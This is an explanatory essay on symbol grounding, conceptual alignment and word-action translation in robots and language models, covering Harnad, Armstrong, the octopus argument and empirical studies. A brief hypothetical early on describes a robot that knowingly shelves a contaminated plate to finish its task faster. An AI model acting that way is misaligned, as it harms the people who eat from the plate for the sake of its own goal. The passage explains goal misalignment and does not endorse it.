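# Shared World Models and Human-AI Communication: Does Translating Between Words and Actions Show Common Concepts?

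## What it means for two minds to share a concept

People now give AI systems instructions in ordinary language, and the systems reply in it, but the two may not mean the same thing by the same words. A person and a machine can apply one word to different sets of things, and the difference can go unnoticed as long as they agree on the cases they encounter together. Philosophers, psychologists and roboticists have all worked on this problem. One proposal is to link words to perception and action in both parties, then test the link by translating an instruction into behaviour, translating the behaviour back into a description, and comparing that description with the original instruction. A small example in which two parties clearly do not share a concept makes this proposal easier to judge.

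### One word, two concepts

Suppose a person and a household robot both use the word "clean" for plates. The robot learned the word from photographs and applies it to any plate with no visible dirt. The person applies it to any plate with too few germs to make anyone ill. Here is how they would sort five plates.

| Plate | Robot: "no visible dirt" | Person: "no germs" |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh from a hot dishwasher | clean | clean |
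| Scrubbed with soap, sanitized, left to air-dry | clean | clean |
| Crusted with yesterday's sauce | not clean | not clean |
| Smeared with juice from raw chicken | not clean | not clean |
| Wiped with a dirty cloth until it shines | **clean** | **not clean** |

The person and the robot agree on four plates because the same washing removes both dirt and germs. The CDC, the US public-health agency, defines cleaning in *Cleaning and Disinfecting* as removing germs, dirt and impurities with water, soap and scrubbing, and says that in most situations this alone removes most germs. It also advises cleaning a surface before disinfecting it, since leftover dirt makes it harder for the chemicals to kill germs. In a well-run kitchen, then, dirt and germs are present or absent together unless something unusual happens to a plate, such as being wiped with a cloth that removes the dirt but leaves bacteria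 behind. Conversely, a boiled plate with an old tea stain is clean for the person and dirty for the robot, so neither concept is just a stricter version of the other.

Some people also confuse these ideas, thinking that disinfecting is the same as cleaning or sanitizing, according to MedlinePlus, a US government site for patients. People who write hygiene rules have to distinguish them. One American food-service code, on the legal database eCode360, requires utensils to be "clean to sight and touch", has separate provisions for sanitizing them, and requires that cloths for wiping up food spills be used for nothing else. The robot would meet the requirement that utensils look clean, but it has no concept of the other requirements.

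### Word, concept, world model, goal

The person and the robot already share a word, and they may come to share more. Speakers in conversation pick up each other's vocabulary (lexical entrainment) and sentence patterns (syntactic priming). *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) counts both effects as key examples of alignment between speakers. *Linguistic alignment* is this convergence on the same words and phrasing, whether or not the speakers mean the same thing by them. If the person starts saying "spick and span", the robot may start saying it too, but it will still put the plate with the bacteria in the cupboard.

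A *concept* is a way of grouping cases that a system uses to classify, predict and act. *Conceptual alignment* holds when two systems apply a word to the same cases and draw the same consequences from it, including in unfamiliar situations. Unfamiliar situations are especially important because systems can easily agree on familiar cases without sharing a concept. Rane and colleagues cite an image classifier that learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf photographs, so its answers looked correct on snowy pictures of wolves. They also cite a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian because, in their account, the system had no concept of someone crossing a street away from a crosswalk. Consequences matter as much as cases. The person infers from "clean" that a child can eat off the plate, while the robot infers, at most, that the plate looks like the ones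 already on the shelf.

Even if the robot is repaired so that its "clean" means "no germs", it may still shelve the shiny plate if it predicts that a cloth removes everything it touches. Its concept now matches the person's, but its *world model*, its internal model of how things are and what would follow from an action, does not. If that is repaired too, a robot built to empty the sink as fast as possible may still shelve the plate while correctly representing that it is covered in bacteria. The remaining difference is in goals, and further work on the word "clean" will not remove it.

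So three different faults can lead to the same plate being put in the same cupboard, and each needs its own remedy. A shared goal also doesn't make up for a missing concept. Rane and colleagues illustrate this with a classic finding from developmental psychology. Young children who watch someone pour equal amounts of liquid into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one believe that the tall glass holds more. A child and an adult who both want to divide the juice fairly will still quarrel over it, because the adult has a concept of volume that the child lacks.

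### Two senses of "world model"

The definition of a world model above combines understanding and prediction, which researchers often treat separately. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), following earlier work by Ding and colleagues, distinguishes a use of the term centred on understanding from one centred on prediction. On the understanding view, a good model has an internal state that captures the structure of the situation well enough to inform control and explanation, and prediction serves mainly as a training signal for learning such a state. On the prediction view, a good model can simulate how the world might unfold, generating candidate futures for a planner to choose among.

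*Physical AI* (2026) treats these as two interdependent aspects of one model. A cup, for example, has a shape, position and orientation, but it can also be grasped, holds liquid and spills when tilted. A system that represented only the cup's geometry could locate it but not predict what happens next. The survey also says a good model should distinguish what it has observed directly from what it has estimated and what it has not observed at all. In the plate example, neither the person nor the robot can see germs. The person estimates whether they are there from the shine she sees and the cloth she remembers. The robot cannot make that estimate because it has no variable for germs.

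*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) defines a world model by its function. A world model takes the history of an agent's interactions and, optionally, a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts how the relevant parts of the environment may evolve. It may first compress the history h_t into a belief state, s_t = f(h_t), and predict from that. The definition doesn't specify what the state consists of, so it could be pixels, objects, learned features, symbols, or even expected rewards. Two systems can therefore both have good world models but no internal vocabulary in common. The survey also cautions that a plausible prediction does not establish control over actions or usefulness for decisions. For example, a robot might generate a flawless video of itself wiping a plate, but the video would hold no information about whether the plate is safe to eat from.

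### Harnad's symbol grounding problem

*Grounding* is the link between a symbol and the things, perceptions or actions it stands for. The psychologist Stevan Harnad gave the difficulty of making that link its usual name, the symbol grounding problem. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) considers systems of arbitrary tokens, such as scratches on paper or events in a computer, that are combined by rules based only on the tokens' shape. An outsider can interpret the tokens, but Harnad asks how that interpretation could be intrinsic to the system, "rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

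Harnad borrows one illustration from the philosopher John Searle, who imagined answering Chinese messages by following rules for manipulating the characters. Searle's replies would pass for a native speaker's, but he would not understand a word. Harnad's own illustration is someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where each meaningless string of characters leads only to others. Learning Chinese this way as a second language is hard but perhaps possible, since people who decipher ancient scripts do something similar by relying on a first language and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thinks it is impossible to learn Chinese as a *first* language this way, even with the whole of Chinese literature added. His claim now bears on what language models can learn from text alone.

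To avoid defining symbols only in terms of other symbols, Harnad grounds some of them in the senses. A system first needs iconic representations, analog copies of its sensory input, which let it judge whether two horses look alike. It then needs categorical representations, which keep only the features that reliably distinguish horses from mules, donkeys and anything else it might confuse with them. The word "horse" names such a category. Once "horse" and "stripes" are grounded this way, the system can define "zebra" as "horse" plus "stripes", and the new word inherits its grounding from the old ones. Someone who had never seen a zebra could then recognise one at first sight. Harnad suggested that neural networks could learn the features. More recently, in *Vector Grounding?*, he has responded to the idea that networks face a grounding problem of their own, and he insists that the symbols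 of vector algebra are as arbitrary in shape as any others.

Harnad proposes a behavioural test of whether a system can tell apart, name and describe everything its symbols stand for. Within its kitchen, the robot could do rather well on this test. It can compare two plates, pick out the ones it calls clean, and find "a clean plate next to the kettle" from the description. The robot's "clean" and the person's are both grounded, but in different ways, and a test built for one system at a time will not reveal that difference.

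### Armstrong's encyclopaedia

The AI alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong (2020) describes a two-party version of the problem in *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*. He imagines a detailed encyclopaedia of the world, E, written in Linear A, the script of Minoan Crete. Nobody could read Linear A as of December 2026 (Altuntaş, 2026, *3,800-Year-Old Phaistos Disk's Script...*). According to an article on the South African site Stuff, every ancient language that scholars have deciphered had an anchor, usually a bilingual text or a known relative, and Linear A has neither.

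The work Altuntaş describes relates undeciphered texts to one another without any link to known meanings, and it does not yield the meaning of any word. Brent Davis of the University of Melbourne compared which signs occur together within words, and found strong statistical support for the idea that Linear A and the Phaistos Disk, a stamped clay disk from Crete, record the same language or close relatives. He has now given trial sound values to all 45 signs on the disk. With these values, 108 of its 115 distinct pairs of neighbouring signs also occur in Linear A, although he chose the values to make that match as large as possible.

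We now add R, a short text in both Linear A and English. R contains far less information than E, but it turns E from a nearly useless text into a readable encyclopaedia. Armstrong points out that it does this without changing the amount of information in E, in the technical sense of entropy, because what R restores is the link between the symbols and the world.

His notation makes the step explicit. Let W be the world, F_W a set of its features, and Q_W a probability distribution over those features, which records what tends to go with what. Agent A, the author of the encyclopaedia, has a set of symbols F_A and a grounding map from features to symbols:

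g_A : F_W → F_A

A reader, B, has English symbols F_B and a map of the same kind, g_B : F_W → F_B. The encyclopaedia sets down much of what A knows about Q_W, in A's symbols. To use it, B needs a route from A's symbols to B's own, and R supplies one:

g_B ∘ g_A⁻¹ : F_A → F_B

The formula is read from right to left. It takes one of A's symbols, undoes A's grounding to get back to a feature of the world, then applies B's grounding to find B's symbol for that feature. In the kitchen example, undoing the grounding of the robot's "clean" gives the feature "no visible dirt", which the person would call something like "spotless". So the correct translation of the robot's "clean" is "spotless", even though the person also has the word "clean".

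Using the inverse of A requires two things. First, the inverse must exist, and it exists only if A has a different symbol for each feature. If one word covers two features, the word alone doesn't determine which was meant. Second, someone has to find the inverse from examples, and the examples may not reveal a mistake. For instance, a phrasebook compiled from the first four plates in the table would wrongly pair "clean" with "clean".

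A short key R is enough to translate E because A and B both already had grounded symbols, and had grounded them in the same world. Armstrong compares E with E′, a text that holds just as much information but comes from a random process. Perhaps some key could turn E′ into truths about the world, but that key would have to contain essentially all of those truths itself. This is somewhat encouraging for people and robots, since they work in the same kitchen, even if they attend to different things in it.

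### Grounded as what, and in which contexts?

The formula assumes that the world comes ready divided into features, and Armstrong goes on to drop that assumption. "Human being" is a useful symbol, he notes, though nobody can define it cleanly in terms of physics. In the revised version each agent's grounding starts from its own private history of inputs and outputs, h_A or h_B. B has no direct access to A's history, beliefs or grounding, and has to estimate all of them. Write f_BA for B's interpretation of A's symbol f_A. B regards the symbol as perfectly grounded if B has some symbol f_B of its own such that, for every history h_B and value n,

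Q_B(f_BA = n | h_B, g_B) = Q_B(f_B = n | h_B, g_B)

In words: whatever B has experienced, B's estimate of what A's symbol registers equals B's own estimate of the thing itself.

Hardly anything meets that standard. Suppose the symbol is the number of people in a room. B should trust A's count when A is in the room and B is outside, but not when they swap places. Even from inside, A might mistake a lifelike robot for a person in poor light. Whether B should trust A depends on what A is in a position to know, which a yes-or-no answer can't capture. So Armstrong stops asking whether A's symbols are well grounded and instead asks, "What are the symbols of A grounded as, and in what contexts?" Answering that takes messy empirical work to assess another agent's knowledge, accuracy and honesty.

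The kitchen example supports his claim. When the robot calls a plate "clean" after a hot dishwasher cycle, that is good evidence that the plate has no germs, but after a wipe by hand it is only evidence that the plate is shiny. The robot's "clean" is grounded in both cases, so knowing that it is grounded doesn't help anyone decide whether to eat off the plate.

Armstrong acknowledges a limitation of putting everything in terms of B's estimates. Suppose A feels fear and disgust together only when A is cold. B might model that combination as a single feature, "cold", and use it to predict the temperature correctly every time, though A's model contains no such feature. B could be wrong about everything inside A and still find A's symbols well grounded, so a reliable translation does not show that A and B share a concept.

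Conversely, different concepts can produce the same behaviour. Armstrong borrows "gavagai", a word the philosopher W. V. O. Quine invented to show that behaviour may not settle a translation, and imagines an agent who has only ever seen white rabbits. Its "gavagai" may mean "white rabbit", or it may mean "rabbit" while the agent also believes that all rabbits are white. The two meanings are almost equivalent in every situation the agent has met so far. The robot's "clean" is ambiguous in the same way. Watching the robot wash ordinary plates reveals almost nothing, because the concepts agree on those plates. The plate wiped with the dirty cloth is a better test, but if the robot shelves it, "clean" may still mean either "no visible dirt" or, if the robot's world model wrongly treats every shiny plate as germ-free, "no germs". Showing the robot a laboratory swab from the plate, and watching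 whether it stops calling the plate "clean", might distinguish the two, provided the robot can interpret the swab.

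## How words are linked to perception and action

Words can be linked to the world through the senses, through action, or second-hand, through patterns in what other people have written. The kitchen robot learned "clean" from photographs, which show dirt but not germs. A person links the word to scrubbing, the smell of an old sponge, and warnings about raw chicken. The first large language models had only patterns in text, and philosophers and computer scientists still disagree about whether those are enough for a word to mean anything.

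### Linking words to the senses

In 1999 the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou proposed that human concepts consist of *perceptual symbols*. On this view, seeing and handling footballs leaves partial records in the brain's sensory and motor systems, and thinking of a football reactivates some of them. The word "football" gets its meaning from its connection to those records, which include the look of a pitch, the sound of the ball and the movement of a kick.

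Roboticists can build a simple version of this. Deb Roy of MIT equipped a robot arm called Ripley with cameras and a small vocabulary for the objects on its table. A colour word stood for a range of camera readings, so Ripley could respond to "blue" by finding an object whose readings fell in that range.

Roy's approach needs someone to work out a sensory model for each kind of word. Contrastive training, which OpenAI popularised in 2021 with a model called CLIP, instead learns from huge numbers of images that already have captions:

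1. Take a batch of N images with their N captions. One network turns each image into a vector, a list of numbers, and a second network turns each caption into a vector of the same length.
2. Compute the similarity s_ij between every image i and every caption j. This gives an N-by-N table with the true pairs on its diagonal.
3. For each image, compute a loss, L_i = −log [exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij/τ)]. The loss is small when the image is much more similar to its own caption than to the other captions. The number τ sets how heavily near misses count. Do the same for each caption against all the images.
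4. Adjust both networks slightly to lower the average loss, then repeat with a new batch.

After training on many batches, the system gives a photograph of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" similar vectors, and it can label a new image by choosing the candidate caption with the closest vector. It learns only distinctions that help it match captions to pictures. For example, the networks learn to separate a crusted plate from a shiny one, because the two look different and have different captions, but they don't learn to separate two shiny plates when one is covered in bacteria, because those look the same and have the same caption.

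An older captioning system made a similar mistake. Stefik and Price (2024), in *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*, retell a story from the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li about a program written by her student Andrej Karpathy. Its captions were impressively accurate until it described a tourist's snapshot of a bronze statue of a man on horseback, in a Spanish plaza, as a man riding a horse down a street. Stefik and Price point out that people know a real horse would not stand still on a pedestal in a public square. Training a system to match captions to still pictures does little to teach it how horses behave.

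### Linking words to action

The psychologist James Gibson used the word *affordance* for what an object allows a particular creature to do. A chair affords sitting to an adult and climbing to a toddler. A word such as "heavy" could take part of its meaning from affordances and part from motor programs, the routines that control a movement. The robot Ripley could lift an object and register the force on its arm, which gave it information about the meaning of "heavy" that a camera could not provide.

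There is some evidence that human brains link words to action. Action words engage the motor cortex, which controls movement, and damage to it impairs people's processing of those words. Stefik and Price favour building AI systems that learn as infants do, by handling objects and adjusting what they have learned based on the results. By their account, though, such systems had not yet surpassed the abilities of a child too young to walk.

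Acting on the world corrects a learner's concept only if the relevant consequences reach the learner. A robot that tried to lead the bronze horse away would soon discover its mistake, because it would meet consequences that the bronze-horse program missed. The kitchen robot would not discover its mistake, because shelving a contaminated plate gives it the same feedback as shelving a safe one, and the illness comes later, to somebody else.

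In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) raise a more basic objection to both routes. Tying the word "dog" to a stored image of a dog, or to a routine for patting one, links one internal representation to another. It doesn't explain what makes the image or the routine about dogs. If the answer is that the image resembles dogs, we still need to explain why resemblance makes it about them. For this reason, they think Harnad's proposal to ground symbols in sensory representations is missing a step.

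### Traces of the world in text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector. During training, it predicts the next token, compares its prediction with the actual token, and adjusts its parameters to reduce the error. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors.

How often words appear together can carry information about the world because people mostly write about the world. Armstrong pairs "gavagai" with a second unknown word, "snark". Suppose we suspect that "gavagai" means either "rabbit" or "cooked meal", and that "snark" means "fur". If "snark" nearly always accompanies "gavagai", then "gavagai" probably means "rabbit". If it almost never does, "cooked meal" is more likely. This helps us choose between the two meanings without anyone pointing at a rabbit.

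Coelho Mollo and Millière describe this as an imprint that the world leaves on language. People tend to tell events in the order they happened and to put words for related things close together. The imprint is partial because people rarely write down what everyone can see or feel. Armstrong's inference also starts from a guess about what "snark" means.

### The octopus argument

In *Climbing towards NLU*, the linguists Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone, however much it receives. They define *form* as the observable part of language, such as marks, pixels or movements of the mouth. They define *meaning* as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to convey. Understanding means recovering i from e. Intents concern things outside language, such as a window that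 someone wants open, so they argue that a system that has received only expressions has no signal from which to learn which intents go with them.

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A itself. It handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. The octopus has never connected "coconut" or "rope" with any object, so it repeats something B wrote in similar cases, "Cool idea, great job!" Finally, a bear chases A, who has a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus cannot give any useful advice. When Bender and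 Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, a language model of the time, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

In a second, simpler example, Bender and Koller imagine training a model on all the Java code on GitHub, without running any of it, and then asking the model for a program's output. They call this test patently unfair, and they use it to show that a program's text doesn't include what the program does when it runs.

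Bender and Koller limit their claim to systems that learn from form alone. They accept that photographs, records of whether a conversation succeeded, or even the unit tests in Java code, which pair inputs with expected outputs, could supply some of what is missing. They also discuss programs that learn to translate between two languages without any example translations. They write that if such programs became as accurate as programs trained on example translations, this would seem to contradict their argument, unless accurate translation does not require understanding. The possibility that it does not matters for any attempt to use translation as a test of shared concepts.

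The octopus argument makes a claim about principle and a prediction about behaviour, and the prediction has held up poorly. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that language models often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. In their retelling, the castaways might never notice the switch. That leaves the intuition that the octopus's replies, however good, mean nothing except to the people who read them.

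### Replies to the octopus

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, the psychologist Steven Piantadosi and the AI researcher Felix Hill (2022) argue that meaning does not depend on pointing at things. They note that "justice" has no obvious object to point to, and that people readily understand "aphid-sized accordion", which refers to nothing. Even a postage stamp need not be a particular kind of object. It could be microscopic, made of glass, or larger than a house, and for a colony of intelligent ants it might be a pheromone. Roughly, a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter to have it delivered. The word's meaning lies in its *conceptual role*, its relations to "payment", "letter" and "delivery". Because people understood how stamps relate to payment, they knew as soon as credit cards arrived that they could buy stamps with them.

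Piantadosi and Hill argue that text can reveal such relations because human concepts helped to produce it. They compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, important for some words but not others. The octopus lacks the part of the meaning of "coconut" that concerns how coconuts look, much as someone who doesn't know that water is H₂O lacks part of the meaning of "water".

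This reply works better for "justice" than for "clean". Conceptual alignment includes agreement about which things a word applies to, as well as about what follows when it applies. An octopus with a perfect conceptual role for "coconut" would agree with A about everything that follows from something being a coconut, but it still couldn't pick one out of a pile of fruit.

Other replies still require reference but relax the conditions for it. *Peano* refers to a mathematician whom nobody alive has met, because speakers have passed the name down. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen apply this idea to language models, which may inherit the reference of words from the community whose writing they learn from. It also reports that the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick would rather settle the question by examining the models'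 internal representations than by thought experiment. In a 2022 survey, about half of the language-technology researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that reference matters and ask whether a language model can have it. A model manipulates vectors purely as numbers, and their *vector grounding problem* is how those vectors could be about things in the world without human interpreters supplying the connection. They distinguish this referential grounding from four other things researchers call grounding: ties to sensory representations, ties to other words, agreement between speakers in conversation, and ties to a database.

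Their answer draws on theories of representation from the philosophy of biology and sets two conditions. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, even if only through a long chain of intermediaries. It must also have the *function* of carrying that information, meaning that evolution, learning or training preserved the state because it did so. Neurons that detect edges have this function because detecting edges helped animals survive. The second condition makes error possible, since a state can fail to perform its function.

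Text satisfies the first condition indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because they learned of it from others, and a language model likewise learns of it from what people have written. The second condition is harder to satisfy because a model's immediate task is to predict tokens, which concerns only language. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on fine-tuning, the further training that developers use to make a chatbot helpful and accurate. If that training rewards true answers, it preserves internal states that help to produce them, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. They argue more tentatively that learning to predict can sometimes satisfy the condition without fine-tuning. For example, networks trained only to predict moves in a board game developed internal states that track the position of the pieces,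 and those states affect the moves they predict.

A weakness of the fine-tuning argument is that people who rate a chatbot's answers can reward only what they believe to be true. Most raters shown a photograph of the shiny plate would approve the answer "clean", and training would then preserve a state that tracks their opinion rather than the germs. Other objections concern the whole approach. In a comment on a blog post about the paper, Wojciech Kryszak points out that people also select the internal states of a simple industrial controller for guiding successful behaviour, and asks what the difference is. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept the comparison, since they claim only that some of a model's states are about the world, not that the model has a mind or understands anything. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant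 kind but maintains that the problem remains unsolved.

On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. A language model that sends commands to a robot through a separate controller gains no new reference just because the robot moves. They find newer robot controllers more interesting, because their training links images, bodily states and movements to success at a task. A model's states may also have real content that doesn't match human concepts because training rewarded the model for different things, as with the robot's "clean". This possibility matters more for communication than the original problem does.

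### Early evidence on colour and space

While the philosophical argument continued, researchers began testing what models had learned from text alone. Colour was an obvious place to start because its structure can be measured. Abdou and colleagues compared text-only models' vectors for colour words with CIELAB, a colour space in which distance approximates how different two colours look to people, and found that the two structures corresponded. Liétard and colleagues found that language models' vectors for cities and countries predicted GPS coordinates and shared borders better than chance, and that larger models did better.

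Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested how much help a model needs to connect such a structure to the world. They gave GPT-3 a few colour words with their RGB codes, the numbers a screen uses to display a colour (255, 0, 0 for "red"). GPT-3 could then produce good codes for other colour words. In a second task, they drew small grid worlds out of text characters and labelled a few positions "left" or "north". GPT-3 could extend the labels to unseen grids, even after the researchers rotated the world, but smaller models could not.

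The rotated grids show that a model cannot work out which way north is from the relations between direction words alone. If you turn a map by 90 degrees, north is still opposite south and next to east and west. The model can work out the direction once it has a few examples. This fits both sides of the octopus debate rather well. Text had supplied most of the structure, as Piantadosi and Hill would expect, but the model needed something outside ordinary text to link that structure to a particular grid or colour code.

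### Comparing human and model ratings of 4,442 words

Colour and geography are favourable cases because people write about both constantly. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They used two existing sets of human ratings. In the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete they are. In the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience a thing through each of six senses and through actions with each of five body parts. Xu and colleagues put the same questions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini, covering about 4,442 words and 18 dimensions. The models repeatedly answered that they had no body, so the researchers changed "do you experience" to "do human beings experience".

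They then compared each model with individual people, using agreement between pairs of people as the benchmark. The table shows the number of dimensions on which they found no evidence that a model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

| Model | Main training input | Non-sensorimotor (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
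| GPT-3.5 | text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | text | 2 | 0 | 0 |

All four models did best on qualities such as pleasantness, where GPT-3.5's average ratings correlated with people's at 0.90. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models may have done worse on movement because people describe movements less often than sights and sounds, or because concepts of movement depend more on having a body. The pattern remained when the researchers controlled for concreteness, so the difficulty of concrete words doesn't fully explain it.

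One way to estimate the effect of images is to compare GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, and Gemini with PaLM, on each dimension. The gains were largest on the dimensions most closely related to vision in the human ratings, as expected if images matter. The correlation with people's ratings of concreteness, a strongly visual dimension, rose from 0.71 for GPT-3.5 to 0.93 for GPT-4, while the correlation for pleasantness rose only from 0.90 to 0.93. Across the 18 dimensions, how closely a dimension was related to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains and 26% in Gemini's. Touch ratings improved too, perhaps because people and models can partly infer how a thing feels from how it looks.

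But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides being trained on images, and OpenAI has not disclosed most of them. Gemini was also trained on images, yet it matched people on none of the sensory dimensions. Xu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, and it performed about as well as GPT-4, so it is hard to attribute most of GPT-4's advantage to images. The four main models date from 2023 and early 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

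The ratings also may not measure a link between words and perception, since a model can learn from text that people rate "rose" highly for smell without connecting the word to a smell. Hollander, in *Evaluating sensorimotor knowledge in large language models*, gave language models the original Lancaster instructions, found that they struggled, and proposed fine-tuning as a remedy. *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026) tests this with GPT-4o-mini. The model estimates a rating, and training adjusts its weights to bring the estimate closer to the human rating. This makes the concern more pressing, because any improvement comes from ratings that people supplied and not from any experience of smell.

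### A controlled comparison of training inputs

Commercial models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of their training data. In *Grounded and Well-rounded*, Mickus, Zosa and Paperno (2023) trained their own small models on videos captioned in English and Chinese. Every model produced English captions, but some worked from the video, some from a Chinese caption and some from another English caption. They then picked groups of models with nearly equal accuracy and counted how often two models predicted the same word.

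Models with the same kind of input agreed more, so models with equal accuracy did not always behave the same way. If you draw one pair of models with the same input and one pair with different inputs, the first pair has the higher agreement 88% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The figure fell to 52% when all the models received English text during testing and differed only in whether they had also trained on video or Chinese. Mickus and colleagues take even this small difference as evidence that richer input changes how a model processes language, and it is, though the change in these models was slight.

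### Armstrong's forecast

In 2020 Armstrong predicted, based on the claim that language models lack grounding, that the GPT series would level off at or near the best human ability. He reasoned that a model can learn to write like a human by using a simplified model of how people produce text. As long as that works, nothing in training pushes it towards a model of the physics, biology and other sciences behind what people write about. He suggested testing this by training GPT-3 or a successor on physics papers from before 1904 to see whether it could come up with relativity. He would have been "extremely surprised, and mildly terrified" if it did.

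AI progress in mathematics has since outpaced the forecast. In 2026, successors to the systems Armstrong was writing about solved major open problems that the best human mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

Text alone may not have been enough, because current models also learn from images and from reinforcement learning, which rewards success at a task rather than resemblance to human writing. Armstrong had named reinforcement learning as one thing that could move a model beyond imitation, so his mechanism may be partly right even though his forecast was wrong. Conceptual role also accounts for much of the meaning of mathematical concepts, since a prime number has no appearance and a computer can check a proof without a camera or a hand. We would learn more about physical concepts from his relativity test. To find out how much text contributes by itself, someone would have to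 train a model as large as today's without images or rewards and compare the two, as Mickus and colleagues did with models of about 64 million parameters.

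## Translating between words and actions in both directions

Most research on robots and language has covered only one direction of translation, usually from instructions to behaviour. A robot may carry out "push the red cube" and still be unable to report that it pushed a red cube. Some roboticists have built systems that translate both ways, partly for safety. Yamada (2019), in *Learning of Language Grounding in Robot Behavior by Recurrent Neural Networks*, points out that robots working near people may injure someone, and that investigators will find the cause more easily if they can understand the robot's behaviour. Two-way translation also lets researchers test the link between a robot's words and its actions by translating from one to the other and back.

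### Two maps and a round trip

*Word-action translation* needs two maps. The execution map, E, takes an instruction w and a scene c and produces an action a. The description map, D, takes an action and the scene it happened in and produces words.

E(w, c) = a

D(a, c) = w

Both maps need the scene because words alone don't determine a movement. Yamada gives the example "grasp the red ball", which requires different joint angles depending on where the ball is.

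A *round-trip test* applies one map after the other and checks that the start comes back. Starting from words, the condition is

D(E(w, c), c) ≈ w

and starting from an action, it is

E(D(a, c), c) ≈ a

A robot that passes the test from words for every instruction must act differently whenever two instructions differ in meaning. If it moved in exactly the same way for "push red slowly" and "push red fast", the description map would give both movements the same description, which could match at most one of the two instructions. The robot need not act correctly, since one that pulls when told to push, and describes pulling as "push", would also pass.

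### What counts as getting the instruction back

The symbol ≈ stands for equivalence of meaning. If we required identical words, a robot that obeyed "push red slowly" and described the result as "shove cardinal leisurely" would fail. Requiring identical movements would be even less reasonable, because a description leaves out most details of a movement. Two people who correctly follow "push red slowly" will bend their elbows differently.

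Experimenters therefore have to decide which differences to ignore. In *Embodying pre-trained word embeddings through robot actions*, Toyoda, Suzuki and colleagues (2021) accepted any word from the correct group of five synonyms. They counted a movement as a success if the robot moved the correct hand more than 1.8 centimetres in the correct direction at a suitable speed.

Deciding whether two descriptions match is harder in ordinary language. *Learning Bidirectional Translation between Descriptions and Actions with Small Paired Data* (Toyoda, Suzuki and colleagues, 2022) reproduces several captions that people wrote for one recording of someone walking. They include "A person walks forward", "A person takes 4 steps forward", and one that gives the number of steps as five. Suppose a robot is told to take four steps, walks, and then describes its walk with the first caption. That description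 would be adequate for cataloguing films, but it leaves out the number of steps, which matters to someone who wanted the robot to stop before the stairs.

The standard for which instructions are equivalent also has to come from how people use the words. If it came from the robot's own model, the test would measure only whether the robot is consistent with itself.

### Paired autoencoders

Tetsuya Ogata and colleagues published a two-way translator for sentences and arm movements in 2007, but it could not handle complex sentences. *Bidirectional Translation between Robot Actions and Linguistic Descriptions by Aligned Representations* (Yamada, Matsunaga and Ogata, 2018) introduced the design that later work extended. The design uses two *autoencoders*, networks that learn to compress an input into a short code and rebuild the input from it.

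1. The description autoencoder takes in a sentence one word at a time, compresses it into a vector z^dsc, and rebuilds the sentence. Its reconstruction loss, L_dsc, is high when it gives the correct words a low probability.
2. The action autoencoder takes in a sequence of joint angles and camera features, compresses them into a vector z^act, and rebuilds the joint angles. Its reconstruction loss, L_act, is the mean squared error in those angles.
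3. A binding loss pulls the code of each action towards the code of its own description and away from the others. With d for distance and Δ for a fixed margin,

 L_bind = Σ_k d(z_k^act, z_k^dsc) + Σ_k Σ_{j≠k} max{0, Δ + d(z_k^act, z_k^dsc) − d(z_k^act, z_j^dsc)}

The first sum measures how far each action lies from its own description. The second adds a penalty for any other description that isn't at least Δ further from the action than the right one. Training lowers L_dsc + L_act + L_bind.

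After training, the system can pass the code from either encoder to either decoder. To execute an instruction, it encodes the sentence and passes the code to the action decoder, along with what the camera shows. To describe an action, it encodes the movement and passes the code to the description decoder.

Yamada's robot was NAO, a small humanoid with two coloured cubes in front of it. It could push, pull or slide the cube on its left or right, slowly or fast. Each description had three words, such as "push red slowly". There were 72 combinations of action and cube arrangement, and 18 of them were kept out of the training data for testing.

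Toyoda and Suzuki's 2021 study used the same data to address a weakness of word vectors learned from text. Because "fast" and "slowly" occur in similar sentences, their vectors are similar, which doesn't help a robot choose a speed. They added layers that adjust the word vectors during training on the robot's actions, and this clearly separated the two words. The adjusted vectors also helped with words the robot had never seen paired with an action. When all three words of an instruction and the combination of action and cubes were new, the robot succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 28% without the extra layers.

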